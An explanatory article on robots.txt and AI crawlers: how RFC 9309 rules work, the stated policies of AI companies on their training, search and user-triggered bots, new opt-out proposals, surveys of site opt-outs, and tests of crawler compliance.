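# Do AI Scrapers Obey robots.txt? Crawling Rules, Compliance and the Strain on Wikipedia

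## How robots.txt works and what it can ask for

robots.txt is a text file at the root of a website in which the owner lists the addresses that automated programs may or may not request. Its formal name is the Robots Exclusion Protocol. Search engines have long followed such files, and since 2023 many owners have also used them to ask AI companies to keep away from their pages. The file works only as a request. A program that never opens it, or opens it and carries on regardless, can still fetch every page that the server hands out.

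### How a bot requests a page

A bot is any program that requests web pages automatically. Like a browser, it sends the server an address, and the server returns a three-digit status code, usually with some content. A code of 200 means the request succeeded. Codes in the 400s mean the server refuses the request or has no such page, and codes in the 500s mean the server itself failed. Crawlers are bots that find pages by following links and fetch them in bulk.

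Each request also includes a user agent, a line of text meant to identify the program sending the request. The user agent for GPTBot, a crawler run by OpenAI, begins much like an ordinary browser's, then adds the name GPTBot, a version number and a link to a page about the bot. Operators choose this text, so anyone can label a program GPTBot or disguise a crawler as Chrome, and the server cannot detect this from the text alone.

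AI companies send out bots for different purposes. A training crawler collects pages to train AI models. A search crawler indexes pages so that a search engine or assistant can find them later. A user-triggered fetcher loads a page at the moment a person's question to an assistant calls for it. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, sort the names that the large vendors use by these roles:

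| Operator | Training crawler | Search crawler | User-triggered fetcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

Google-Extended is an unusual name in robots.txt because it has no bot of its own. Googlebot, Google's ordinary search crawler, still fetches the pages, and a rule for Google-Extended governs some of the ways Google's generative models may use them. CCBot is the crawler of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a huge archive of web pages from which many AI developers take training text.

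Separate crawler names let a site owner set different rules for training and search. OpenAI leaves sites that disallow OAI-SearchBot out of ChatGPT's search answers, though they can still appear there as plain links. Blocking GPTBot, the crawler for training, does not affect whether a site appears in those answers. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts its visits.

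### From a mailing list to a standard

In 1993 and 1994, web crawlers, then called robots, were causing problems. Some overloaded servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others followed links through endless generated pages or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting a vote. Martijn Koster, a webmaster at the British software company Nexor, had seen crawlers overwhelm his own site. He proposed using one text file at a fixed address on each server, which required no new server software.

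The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) gives the version that most robot authors agreed on through a mailing list on 30 June 1994. Koster wrote in it that the convention was "not enforced by anybody". Three days later Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, told a wider list that most robots in operation already used the method or had promised to support it soon. The arrangement suited both sides because owners kept robots out of places where they did damage, and the robots avoided pages of little use to an index.

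The 1994 format had only two kinds of line, one to name a robot and one to disallow a path. *RFC, draft 1* (Koster, 1996) added a line to allow a path. In *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, Koster (1996) reviewed the additions users had requested and advised against most of them, because they would make the file harder to write and parse. One was a line setting how long a robot should wait between requests. Accepted practice at the time was to wait at least 30 seconds, which Koster thought too fast for some sites and too slow for others. Another concerned a confusion that has since grown much larger. Site owners used the same disallow line for pages that robots should not retrieve and for pages that robots could retrieve but should not index, and the format gave them no way to specify which they meant.

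For 25 years the protocol was not an official standard, and developers interpreted it in slightly different ways. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) gave this as the reason for making it an internet standard. By then about half a billion websites relied on it, according to *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026). The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it in September 2022 as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022). Koster's three co-authors worked at Google.

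### What a crawler does under RFC 9309

A crawler first requests /robots.txt, in lower case, at the top level of the host. The file's rules cover only that host, so a blog or shop on a subdomain needs its own file.

The crawler's next step depends on the server's response. If the file arrives, the crawler must follow every rule that it can parse. If the server returns a code in the 400s, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server returns a code in the 500s, or the connection fails, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. If the failure lasts a long time (Koster and colleagues suggest 30 days), the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy.

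This distinction is reasonable because a site that returns 404 has published no rules, while a failing server may have rules that the crawler cannot see. But the 400s also include 401 and 403, which servers use to refuse access. If an owner's firewall blocks a crawler and answers its request for robots.txt with a 403, the standard allows the crawler to treat the site as unrestricted. Anthropic similarly advises owners not to rely on blocking its IP addresses, because its bots then cannot read the robots.txt rules that exclude them. Operators also differ slightly in how they classify codes. Google treats 429, the code for too many requests, as a server error, although it falls in the 400s.

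Once it has the file, the crawler looks for its group. A group consists of one or more user-agent lines, each naming a bot, followed by the rules for those bots. The match is not case-sensitive, and if several groups carry the same name, the crawler must combine them. A crawler that finds no group under its own name must obey the group headed by an asterisk. If there is no such group either, no rules apply.

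A rule in the group covers every address that begins with the rule's path. Disallow: /help covers both /help.html and /help/index.html, while Disallow: /help/ covers only the second. An asterisk in a path matches any run of characters, and a dollar sign marks the end of the address. If two rules cover the same address, the crawler should follow the one with the longer path, whatever their order in the file. With Disallow: /drafts/ (8 characters) and Allow: /drafts/press/ (14 characters), a crawler may fetch the press folder and nothing else in the drafts folder. If an allow rule and a disallow rule are equivalent, the crawler should follow the allow rule. It may fetch any address that no rule covers, and it may always fetch robots.txt itself.

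A crawler may keep a copy of robots.txt but should not use it for more than 24 hours unless it cannot reach the file. A new rule can therefore take a day to work, and OpenAI says its search results also take about a day to adjust.

RFC 9309 defines no rule for limiting how fast a crawler makes requests. Many site owners add an unofficial Crawl-delay line, which gives the number of seconds a bot should wait between requests. The standard allows crawlers to interpret extra lines like this but does not require it. Rijo notes that Google ignores Crawl-delay and that Bing has documented support for it since 2009. Anthropic also supports it. A site owner concerned only about server load, the complaint that led to robots.txt, can therefore ask every crawler to stay out of a directory but has no standard way to ask it to slow down.

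### A worked example

Suppose an owner wants to appear in ChatGPT's search answers, wants OpenAI to leave the site out of its training data, and wants no bot at all to open a directory of unfinished pages. This file would do it:

```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

OAI-SearchBot has its own group. For an article outside the drafts, only the rule Allow: / matches, so the bot may fetch the article. For a draft, both rules match, but the disallow rule takes precedence because it is longer, so the bot may not fetch the draft. GPTBot may fetch nothing except robots.txt. ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, has no group under its name, so the last group applies to it.

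| Address | OAI-SearchBot | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| /robots.txt | may fetch | may fetch | may fetch |
| /articles/tides.html | may fetch | may not fetch | may fetch |
| /drafts/tides.html | may not fetch | may not fetch | may not fetch |

Owners are most likely to forget the third line. A bot with its own group does not read the group for everyone, so without that line OAI-SearchBot could fetch the drafts. Owners have to repeat the rules for all bots in each named group, unless they list several names at the head of one group. Koster noticed this repetition in 1996 and considered letting groups inherit rules from each other, but decided that this would add too much complexity when few sites wrote rules for particular robots. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found that by May 2025 reputable news sites mentioned an average of 15.5 AI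 user agents each.

ClaudeBot's column contains a surprise for an owner who meant to refuse AI training in general. The file refuses it to one company.

### What a disallow rule cannot do

Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they refer owners who need protection to real security measures such as HTTP authentication, which requires credentials before serving a page. The file can also expose what an owner wants to hide, because anyone can read it. A line asking crawlers to stay out of /drafts/ reveals that the site has such a directory.

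To disallow AI bots individually, a site owner has to know their names. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compiled a list of 63 AI user agents from four sources. The three most restrictive news sites in their sample disallowed 54 each, so their owners must have researched the names or copied them from someone who had. An owner cannot name a bot whose operator has not made its name public. The alternative is to disallow everything in the group that applies to all bots, but this also turns away ordinary search engines unless the owner writes a separate group for each one that should stay.

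A disallow rule also applies only to future requests, and RFC 9309 defines no way to request the deletion of existing copies. Anthropic describes a rule against ClaudeBot as a signal to exclude a site's "future materials" from its training data. C4, a widely used collection of training text, comes from a Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019, more than four years before OpenAI published the name GPTBot in August 2023. A site owner who wanted to stay out of C4 would have had to block Common Crawl's bot, CCBot, before that snapshot.

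Finally, a robots.txt rule covers whether a bot may fetch a page, not how the operator may use it afterward. A site owner who wants to allow search indexing but not AI training can say so only if the operator uses a separate bot for each. Usage preferences, machine-readable statements of what others may do with a page once they have it, are meant to fill this gap.

### How many sites disallow AI bots

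Site owners quickly added the new crawler names to their robots.txt files. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used Internet Archive copies to track reputable news sites over time. Among those with a robots.txt file, 16% disallowed GPTBot across the whole site in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced it. The share rose to 45% by January 2024 and 53% by May 2024, and was still 53% a year later. Under 5% of the misinformation sites in the same study disallowed GPTBot in May 2025, and popularity alone did not explain the gap.

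Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured the early surge in restrictions on AI training data. They examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three public collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and reconstructed the domains' robots.txt files month by month from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, as restricted if robots.txt closed the whole domain to a crawler run by at least one of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl. The share of restricted tokens rose from around 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. In the largest and best-maintained domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%.

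Websites restricted some companies' crawlers more than others. In the largest C4 domains, rules against OpenAI's crawlers covered 25.9% of tokens, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic's and 4.1% for Meta's. Longpre and colleagues point out that this favours developers whose bots are less well known, as one would expect when sites address crawlers by name. These percentages are shares of text, so a large newspaper counts for far more than a small blog, and the figures can't be compared directly with counts of sites.

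Several surveys of websites cover the second half of 2026. The latest, AnswerIndex's *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026), covers the 10,000 most popular websites on the Tranco list, a public ranking. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled almost 3.5 million sites under the national domains of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurements of visibility in AI answers, read the robots.txt files of young software and finance companies. FT Strategies, which advises publishers, looked at 70 large publishers, chosen to show a range of practice rather than to be representative.

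| Count | Date | Base | Disallow training crawlers | Disallow search crawlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerIndex | 25 November 2026 | 6,368 popular sites with a readable file | GPTBot 16.8%, CCBot 17.8% | OAI-SearchBot 6.7% |
| Lawenda | October 2026 | 3,445,751 reachable sites in five countries | 0.70% (Germany) to 3.82% (Czech Republic), usage preferences included | no separate figure |
| Mehri and colleagues | 7 October 2026 | 569 startup sites | at least one: 3.2% | at least one: 0.5% |
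| FT Strategies | 14 July 2026 | 70 large publishers | GPTBot: 39 of 70 | OAI-SearchBot: 16 of 70 |

Most sites disallow no AI bots. Those that do tend to be popular or to earn their income from what they publish, and they opt out of AI training more often than AI search. In Lawenda's data, 31.3% of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000 opt out of AI training, compared with 0.70% of German sites overall.

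AnswerIndex first published a much higher figure for GPTBot, 25.2%, and corrected it four days later. At 715 sites, the server had answered the request for robots.txt with a 401 or 403 status code, and AnswerIndex had counted these sites as disallowing every bot. Under RFC 9309, those responses mean that no rules apply. Removing the 715 sites accounts for the whole correction, from about 1,785 of 7,083 sites to about 1,070 of 6,368. The figure for OAI-SearchBot fell proportionally further, from 16.2% to 6.7%, because few sites disallow it by rule. Some of the 715 may well also block AI bots at the firewall, which would be a stronger measure than a robots.txt rule, but a count of those rules cannot detect it.

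The headline figure in Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* is similarly doubtful. Zyte, which sells scraping services, found in its September 2026 count of 11,100 popular sites that 12.7% name an AI crawler in a disallow rule, which is plausible beside the other counts. It reached four in ten by adding another 27.2% that disallow all bots from the whole site. Such a rule would also cover OAI-SearchBot unless the file gave that bot its own group, yet AnswerIndex found OAI-SearchBot disallowed on only 6.7% of popular sites with a readable file.

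Lawenda's figures probably understate the share of sites that opt out, because the lists of domains came from Common Crawl, which honours robots.txt and so tends to miss sites that refuse its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. The figures also include many opt-outs that site owners didn't write themselves. Shoptet, a platform that hosts online shops, adds a usage preference against AI training to its customers' robots.txt files unless they change the setting. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%. Where owners must turn on such a setting themselves, at most 2.1% of a provider's sites have it.

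## What AI companies say their bots will obey

Nothing in robots.txt forces a bot to comply, so sites have to rely on the promises of the companies that run the bots. The large AI companies publish pages that name their bots and explain which of them follow the file. The companies make similar promises about training and search crawlers, but they differ on user-triggered fetchers and on how a site can allow one use of its pages while refusing another.

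### Published policies

| Operator | Training and search crawlers | Stated policy | User-triggered fetcher | Stated policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot | follow robots.txt | ChatGPT-User | rules "may not apply" |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot | follow robots.txt | Claude-User | follows robots.txt |
| Google | Googlebot | follows robots.txt | Google-Agent | generally ignores it |
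| Perplexity | PerplexityBot | follows robots.txt | Perplexity-User | generally ignores it |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent, Meta-WebIndexer | follow robots.txt | Meta-ExternalFetcher | may bypass it |

These are promises, and only tests and server logs can show whether the bots keep them.

Under RFC 9309, a robots.txt rule against GPTBot would only keep that bot from requesting pages. OpenAI says it also takes the rule as a sign that the site's content "should not be used in training generative AI foundation models". When one of its bots requests robots.txt, OpenAI may add a marker to the user agent so that site owners whose logs omit the requested URL can still see that the bot fetched the rules.

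Meta's crawler Meta-ExternalAgent collects pages both to train AI models and to index content for the company's products, so a site owner who disallows it refuses both uses. Another crawler, Meta-WebIndexer, gathers pages for search answers from Meta AI, the company's assistant.

The position of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is less clear. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, a reference page for web developers, describes ByteDance's bot, Bytespider, as "widely used for training". The page links to crawler documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and Apple, but not from ByteDance. Many site owners disallow Bytespider anyway. In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, the news media standards body IPTC found that 38.5% of the sites it crawled disallowed Bytespider from the whole site. Only CCBot was disallowed by more, at 41.3%.

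### Names that belong to no bot

Google-Extended is a control name that a site can list in robots.txt to keep pages out of certain Google AI uses. It has no bot of its own, so it never appears in a server log. After Googlebot fetches a page, Google keeps it out of those uses if a disallow rule in the site's Google-Extended group covers the page's address. Applebot-Extended does the same job for pages that Apple's crawler, Applebot, has fetched.

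Google-Extended covers both training Gemini models and grounding answers in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI, according to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026). Gemini is Google's family of AI models, and Vertex AI is Google's platform for businesses that build on them. Grounding means giving a model text from web pages while it composes an answer, so that the answer draws on those pages and can cite them. Because one rule controls both uses, a newspaper can't use Google-Extended to let Gemini cite its articles but not train on them.

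Google-Extended does not cover Google Search, so a site that disallows it can still appear in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results, and in AI Mode, a conversational form of search. Google introduced a separate control for these in 2026, under pressure from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports that Google told the regulator in March that it was developing opt-outs, and that by June the CMA had imposed a binding requirement and Google was testing the control. Owners set it in Search Console, Google's dashboard for websites, not in robots.txt. It applies to a whole property, meaning a site or part of a site registered in the dashboard, and the owner of a smaller property within a larger one can follow the larger one's setting or choose another. The control does not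 affect ordinary search results or AI training.

Compliance is harder to check for a control name than for an actual crawler. If GPTBot ignores a disallow rule, its requests appear in the site's log. But Googlebot fetches a page covered by a Google-Extended rule whether or not Google respects the rule, so the log wouldn't show whether Google had trained a model on that page.

### The user-triggered exception

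Until December 2025, OpenAI told site owners that they could manage all three of its bots through robots.txt. It then removed ChatGPT-User from that sentence, leaving only OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI's stated reason is that a person starts ChatGPT-User's visits. PPC Land concluded that the bot will ignore robots.txt, but OpenAI says only that the rules "may not apply" and doesn't tell owners which ones the bot might still follow.

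Google took a similar position in March 2026, when it documented Google-Agent, the name its AI agents use when they browse and act on websites at a person's request. Google lists it with its other user-triggered fetchers, which generally ignore robots.txt. Perplexity also cites the user's request as its reason for exempting Perplexity-User. Search Engine Journal says Anthropic, by contrast, promises that all three of its bots, including Claude-User, will obey robots.txt.

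The case for the exception rests on a comparison with browsers, which nobody expects to read robots.txt before opening a page. Koster's 1996 draft of the protocol excluded ordinary browsers from its definition of a robot because a person operates them and they don't follow links by themselves. A fetcher that loads one page for one person is much like them in this respect, and OpenAI says ChatGPT-User does not crawl the web automatically.

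A site owner who disallowed all bots ten years ago was probably thinking of crawlers that copy whole sites. If an AI assistant's fetcher obeyed that rule today, the assistant would refuse to summarize a page when a reader pasted in the link, even though the same reader could open the page in another tab and copy out the text by hand. The owner probably didn't mean to block that kind of request.

But people also use assistants without naming a page. OpenAI says that ChatGPT-User may visit a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question. In that case, software chooses the address, and it may open several pages that the person has neither seen nor asked for. This is closer to what a search engine does than a browser. OpenAI uses the same user agent whether the person pastes a link or the assistant finds the page itself, so a site owner can't allow the first kind of visit and block the second.

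The number of fetches matters too. A single automated visit puts little load on a server, but a popular assistant makes such visits for a great many people, and the site may get nothing in return. The blog post *aipref update* explains that many sites aim to reach a human audience and pay for their work with advertising. When an assistant reads the page and passes on the answer, the server still has to deliver the page, but nobody sees the advertisement or the request to subscribe or donate unless the person also follows a link to the site.

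The companies' case is weakest when a rule names a fetcher. A site owner who wrote a blanket rule in 2016 may not have had AI assistants in mind, but a rule against ChatGPT-User is almost certainly aimed at one, and an operator that disregards it is overruling the owner's clear decision. Anthropic's policy for Claude-User also implies that a fetcher can check robots.txt before it loads a page. An operator that complies loses the ability to use that site to answer some questions.

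This dispute affects how people count violations. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, counts every request for an address that robots.txt disallows as a bypass, whatever the operator claims about the bot. OpenAI and Perplexity could say their published policies permit the same request.

Disallowing ChatGPT-User may therefore have no effect. Search Engine Journal points out that site owners who also disallow OAI-SearchBot, to stop all AI traffic, lose their place in ChatGPT's search answers, which OAI-SearchBot controls.

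### Why a rule about fetching cannot express a rule about use

If a bot's operator uses the same copy of a page for both search and training, the site owner must accept both uses or refuse both, even if the bot follows every disallow rule.

Operators can avoid this by running separate crawlers, but that does little about shared archives. Common Crawl's archive goes to developers and researchers with many different purposes, none of whom needs to visit the original site. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports on a video in which Gary Illyes of Google, who co-wrote RFC 9309, said that the standard covers crawling but not what happens to the content later. Google-Extended gets around this limit by using the format of a crawling rule to state a rule about use.

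Publishers have tried many other ways to state such rules. IPTC alone recommends thirteen techniques for opting out of data mining. *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) divides the methods in use into statements, such as terms of service, file metadata and robots.txt, and active measures, such as paywalls and blocking by IP address. The report, published as RFC 9969, covers a September 2024 workshop held by the Internet Architecture Board, which works alongside the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Participants disagreed about what widespread opting out from AI would mean, and the report does not claim a consensus. The RFC is informational, so it sets no rules for crawlers.

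### The AIPREF drafts

In early 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences, or AIPREF, to give sites a common way of stating usage preferences. The group has divided the job between two drafts. The vocabulary draft defines categories of use, such as AI training, and how a preference for or against each one is written. The attachment draft defines where the statement goes. IETF participants proposed two places, a new line in robots.txt and an HTTP header called Content-Usage, which the server sends along with a page or file. In robots.txt, a site that welcomes crawlers but not AI training would write:

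```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The Allow line lets every bot fetch the whole site. The Content-Usage line adds a preference against training on what they fetch, where "n" means no. An operator that supported the draft could use one crawler for both search and training and still treat the two uses differently. The header is sent with each response, so a site could also attach a preference to a single photograph or document.

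IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) acknowledges that preferences of this kind have limits. A company that has not built support for the method used to state a preference will "remain ignorant of that preference". The source of a preference can also be unclear, because a line in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server. A photographer whose work appears on a newspaper's site does not help write that file and may want something different from the newspaper.

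Neither draft is a standard yet. Alissa Cooper, who chaired the IETF from 2017 to 2021 and now directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, reviewed their progress at the start of November in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026). She explains that the working group has adopted both drafts, which means its participants roughly agree on the approach. The attachment draft has been moving slowly. IETF drafts expire after about six months unless their authors renew them, and *AIPREF Content-Usage*, a page by the website audit company Lumar, listed this one as lapsed on 22 August 2026. Lumar found almost no use of the new line or header outside the draft authors' demonstrations.

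The group has argued mostly about definitions. It has nearly settled what counts as AI training, though Cooper reports that some wording is still under discussion. Defining search took longer and caused more heated debate, but participants have provisionally agreed on most of a definition. They have not agreed on a wider category, called AI use, inference or grounding at different times, that covers what a model does with a page after training.

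What an owner gives away by allowing search depends on these definitions. Search engines now place generated answers above their links. If "search" includes those answers, an owner who allows search has also allowed a summary that may replace the visit. If it doesn't, search companies would have to let sites stay in the list of links while leaving them out of the summary. Publishers and search companies have opposite interests, so the dispute will be hard to settle through better drafting. It also concerns inference, the use of models to answer questions. Cooper argues that the industry's attention has shifted from training to inference, which is where the group has made least progress.

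In September 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the web's traffic, introduced Content Signals, a line for robots.txt with three settings: search, ai-input (use of a page in an AI answer) and ai-train. A site might write `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`. The IETF's AIPREF group has long been trying to define a way to state such preferences, but Lumar notes that Content Signals is not on the way to becoming an internet standard. Its effect depends on AI companies choosing to read Cloudflare's format.

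### The shared training opt-out

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced support for a different method, which did not come from either of the working group's drafts. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had submitted it to the IETF that day. The proposal of Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, keeps the familiar robots.txt format and puts a special name where a bot's name would normally go. An owner who wants to refuse AI training everywhere on a site would add two lines:

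```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Kelley calls the name a policy token. Like Google-Extended, it isn't any bot's user agent, but it belongs to no particular company. A company that supports it fetches a page under the ordinary rules, then checks the page's address against the rules in this group to see whether it may train on the content. A disallow rule states a preference against training, and an allow rule states a preference for it. If two rules match, the one with the longer path applies, as in the rest of robots.txt. Adding `Allow: /press-kit/` would open the press kit to training and keep everything else closed.

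Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's software for reading robots.txt discards lines it does not recognise. Someone would have to rewrite such software before it could read a Content-Usage line, but existing software can already read the draft's format, which is a group with a name, an allow rule and a disallow rule. Cooper sees this compatibility as the draft's main advantage over the working group's own version. The draft would also spare site owners from adding each new AI crawler to a growing list.

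The similarity to an ordinary rule is also likely to mislead people. `Disallow: /` in this group does not block requests, so a training crawler that respects the preference may still fetch every page and add to the server's load. Under Kelley's draft, an ordinary rule that uses the asterisk to block all bots does not count as a training preference. A site owner who wants fewer requests and no training needs both the ordinary crawler rules and the new group.

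The four companies plan to apply the signal in different ways:

| Company | Start | What an opt-out will cover | Existing controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | AI training only; grounding has a separate setting | older page tags stop counting as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027 |
| Google | early 2027, as an aim | Gemini training, and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI | a rule that names Google-Extended takes precedence |
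| OpenAI | "in the coming months" | training of generative foundation models | crawler rules such as those for GPTBot continue |
| Anthropic | work has begun; no date | no details yet | no details yet |

According to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), Kelley told the working group's mailing list that Anthropic had started to build support for the opt-out signal. Cooper writes that all four companies have committed to support the signal by 2027, but in their own statements only Microsoft gives a specific date, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not give a year.

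Although the shared opt-out's name mentions only training, Google also applies it to Gemini's grounded answers. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a post in which John Mueller, who represents Google Search to site owners, wrote that Google will treat the opt-out as a disallow for Google-Extended unless the file names Google-Extended explicitly. Because Google-Extended controls both training and grounding, a site that uses the shared signal to refuse training will also drop out of Gemini's grounded answers. An owner who wants to remain in those answers can add a group that allows Google-Extended, but this also permits Gemini training.

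The exception for explicit rules could keep some owners from opting out fully. Suppose a site's file has disallowed Google-Extended from one directory since 2024, and the owner now adds the shared opt-out for the whole site. On a plain reading of Mueller's post, the old group counts as an explicit choice, so Google would go on using everything outside that directory. Google may clarify this before early 2027, but until it does, owners would be wise to make the Google-Extended group match the shared opt-out.

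Microsoft will read the shared signal as a preference about training and offer a separate setting for grounding, which it will allow by default. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, gives the example of a publisher that refuses to let Microsoft train on its articles but lets Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite them. Google-Extended does not offer sites this combination. Another Microsoft option permits grounding in the company's own products but not in the grounding service it sells to other businesses. Site owners can also set the training preference for a single page, and that setting overrides robots.txt. None of these choices affects ordinary Bing rankings.

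Until now, sites have restricted Microsoft's AI with two page tags, NoArchive and NoCache. Sasson warns that once Microsoft detects either of the new preferences anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags across the whole site. Pages without a new grounding preference allow grounding by default, so an owner who adds the shared opt-out with Google or OpenAI in mind might accidentally cancel a restriction on grounding at Microsoft. From 15 December 2026, sites that still use the old tags can use Microsoft's tools for site owners to record a grounding preference that expires on 30 September 2027.

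OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* is less detailed. OpenAI describes its support as voluntary, promises to explain the implementation later and says its existing crawler controls will remain. It has not said what happens if a site allows GPTBot but uses the shared signal to refuse training. Because GPTBot's purpose is to crawl for training, such a file is hard to read as permission to crawl only for other purposes.

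Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF. Anyone can submit such a document, and people submit more than 1,000 a year. The working group may adopt it, merge it into the attachment draft or do neither, and the current version expires on 3 May 2027. Cooper thinks the draft's status may matter little in practice, because if the four companies read the signal and site owners write it, it becomes the usual way to refuse training whatever the IETF decides. She also notes that the companies left out a matching name for search, although the working group already had a largely agreed definition that the draft could have used. Google and Microsoft account for almost the whole web search market, and both support the signal, so a name for search would have let sites declare "search yes, training no" in one place.

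The commitments bind only the companies that made them. Abu-Fadel (2026) stresses in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that publishers would still depend on those companies to keep their word. Meta, Perplexity and ByteDance were not part of the announcement. According to the trade site that published Sasson's article, Meta introduced new commercial terms on the same day, 30 October, that give it the right to crawl the websites of businesses that use its products and to train AI on those sites. The trade site advised those businesses to disallow Meta-ExternalAgent but not Meta-WebIndexer.

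Rijo (2026) reported in *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt* that, by 22 November, Google had already used the new shared opt-out name in its own robots.txt, in rules that keep AI crawlers away from Google Maps. The rules name 41 bots, including GPTBot and ClaudeBot, but not Google-Extended.

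## What tests and server logs show about compliance

A site owner can check whether a bot complies by publishing a disallow rule and searching the server's log for requests that break it. Researchers have done this on small purpose-built sites and busy university sites, and a bot-monitoring company has done it across thousands of publishers. Their results differ widely. In a test that ended in March 2025, seven of the nine AI crawlers that visited obeyed robots.txt. In a 2026 test of twelve AI assistants, only three did not fetch a disallowed page. Most training crawlers from the large American companies obey a rule that closes a whole site, while user-triggered fetchers are much less reliable. Different counting methods explain some of the remaining variation.

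### Small sites built as a test

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues at the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago listed 24 AI user agents and set up two websites with basic text, images and links. One site's robots.txt used an asterisk to disallow all pages for every bot, while the other's disallowed all pages for each AI user agent by name. The researchers linked to both sites from their own pages so that crawlers would find them, and logged every request from September 2024 to March 2025.

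Three of the 24 names, including Google-Extended, do not belong to any bot. Nine of the other 21 bots visited the site. Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and OAI-SearchBot obeyed robots.txt. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched the file and then ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, although nobody on the team had asked ChatGPT to open the site. The remaining twelve, including PerplexityBot, never visited, so the test does not show whether they comply.

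User-triggered fetchers rarely visit an obscure site unprompted, so in November 2024 Liu and colleagues asked AI assistants to open the pages. The assistants in ChatGPT and Meta's products requested robots.txt first and stopped when it disallowed them. OpenAI has since changed its policy on ChatGPT-User, so ChatGPT may behave differently now. Meta's assistant identified itself as FacebookExternalHit and Meta-ExternalAgent, but never as Meta-ExternalFetcher, the name Meta's documentation gives for such visits.

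The crawlers behind GPT apps complied much less. These apps are add-ons in ChatGPT's store, and some load web pages through servers run by outside companies. Liu and colleagues tried the 5,000 most popular apps and traced their visits to 23 crawlers. One crawler read robots.txt and obeyed it. Another tried to read the file but failed because of a bug, a third usually skipped it, and the other 20 never requested it. OpenAI's promises about its own bots don't cover the outside companies, though users may think that ChatGPT itself is reading the page.

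Both test sites had little that a crawler would want, and both barred crawlers from every page, which is the easiest kind of rule to follow. A bot's compliance on these sites is therefore weaker evidence of how it would treat a newspaper archive that closes only a few directories.

### Four versions of one file at Duke University

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied traffic to 36 websites run by their institution, Duke University. Over 40 days in early 2025, they collected about 3.9 million requests and analysed 130 bots that identified themselves. For the main experiment, they chose one site that attracted many bots and changed its robots.txt every two weeks.

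| Version | What robots.txt asked of most bots | How the researchers scored a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Original | stay out of three paths | used for comparison |
| 1 | wait 30 seconds between requests | share of waits that lasted at least 30 seconds |
| 2 | fetch only the directory /page-data/ | share of requests for that directory or robots.txt |
| 3 | fetch nothing | share of requests for robots.txt itself |

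At the university's request, versions 2 and 3 exempted eight bots, including Googlebot and bingbot. A score of 1 means full compliance. The averages below give more weight to bots that made more requests:

| Category | 30-second wait | One directory only | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| AI data scrapers (training crawlers) | 0.560 | 0.352 | 0.771 |
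| AI search crawlers | 0.895 | 0.673 | 0.348 |
| SEO crawlers | 0.645 | 0.832 | 0.639 |
| Search engine crawlers | 0.777 | 0.365 | 0.186 |
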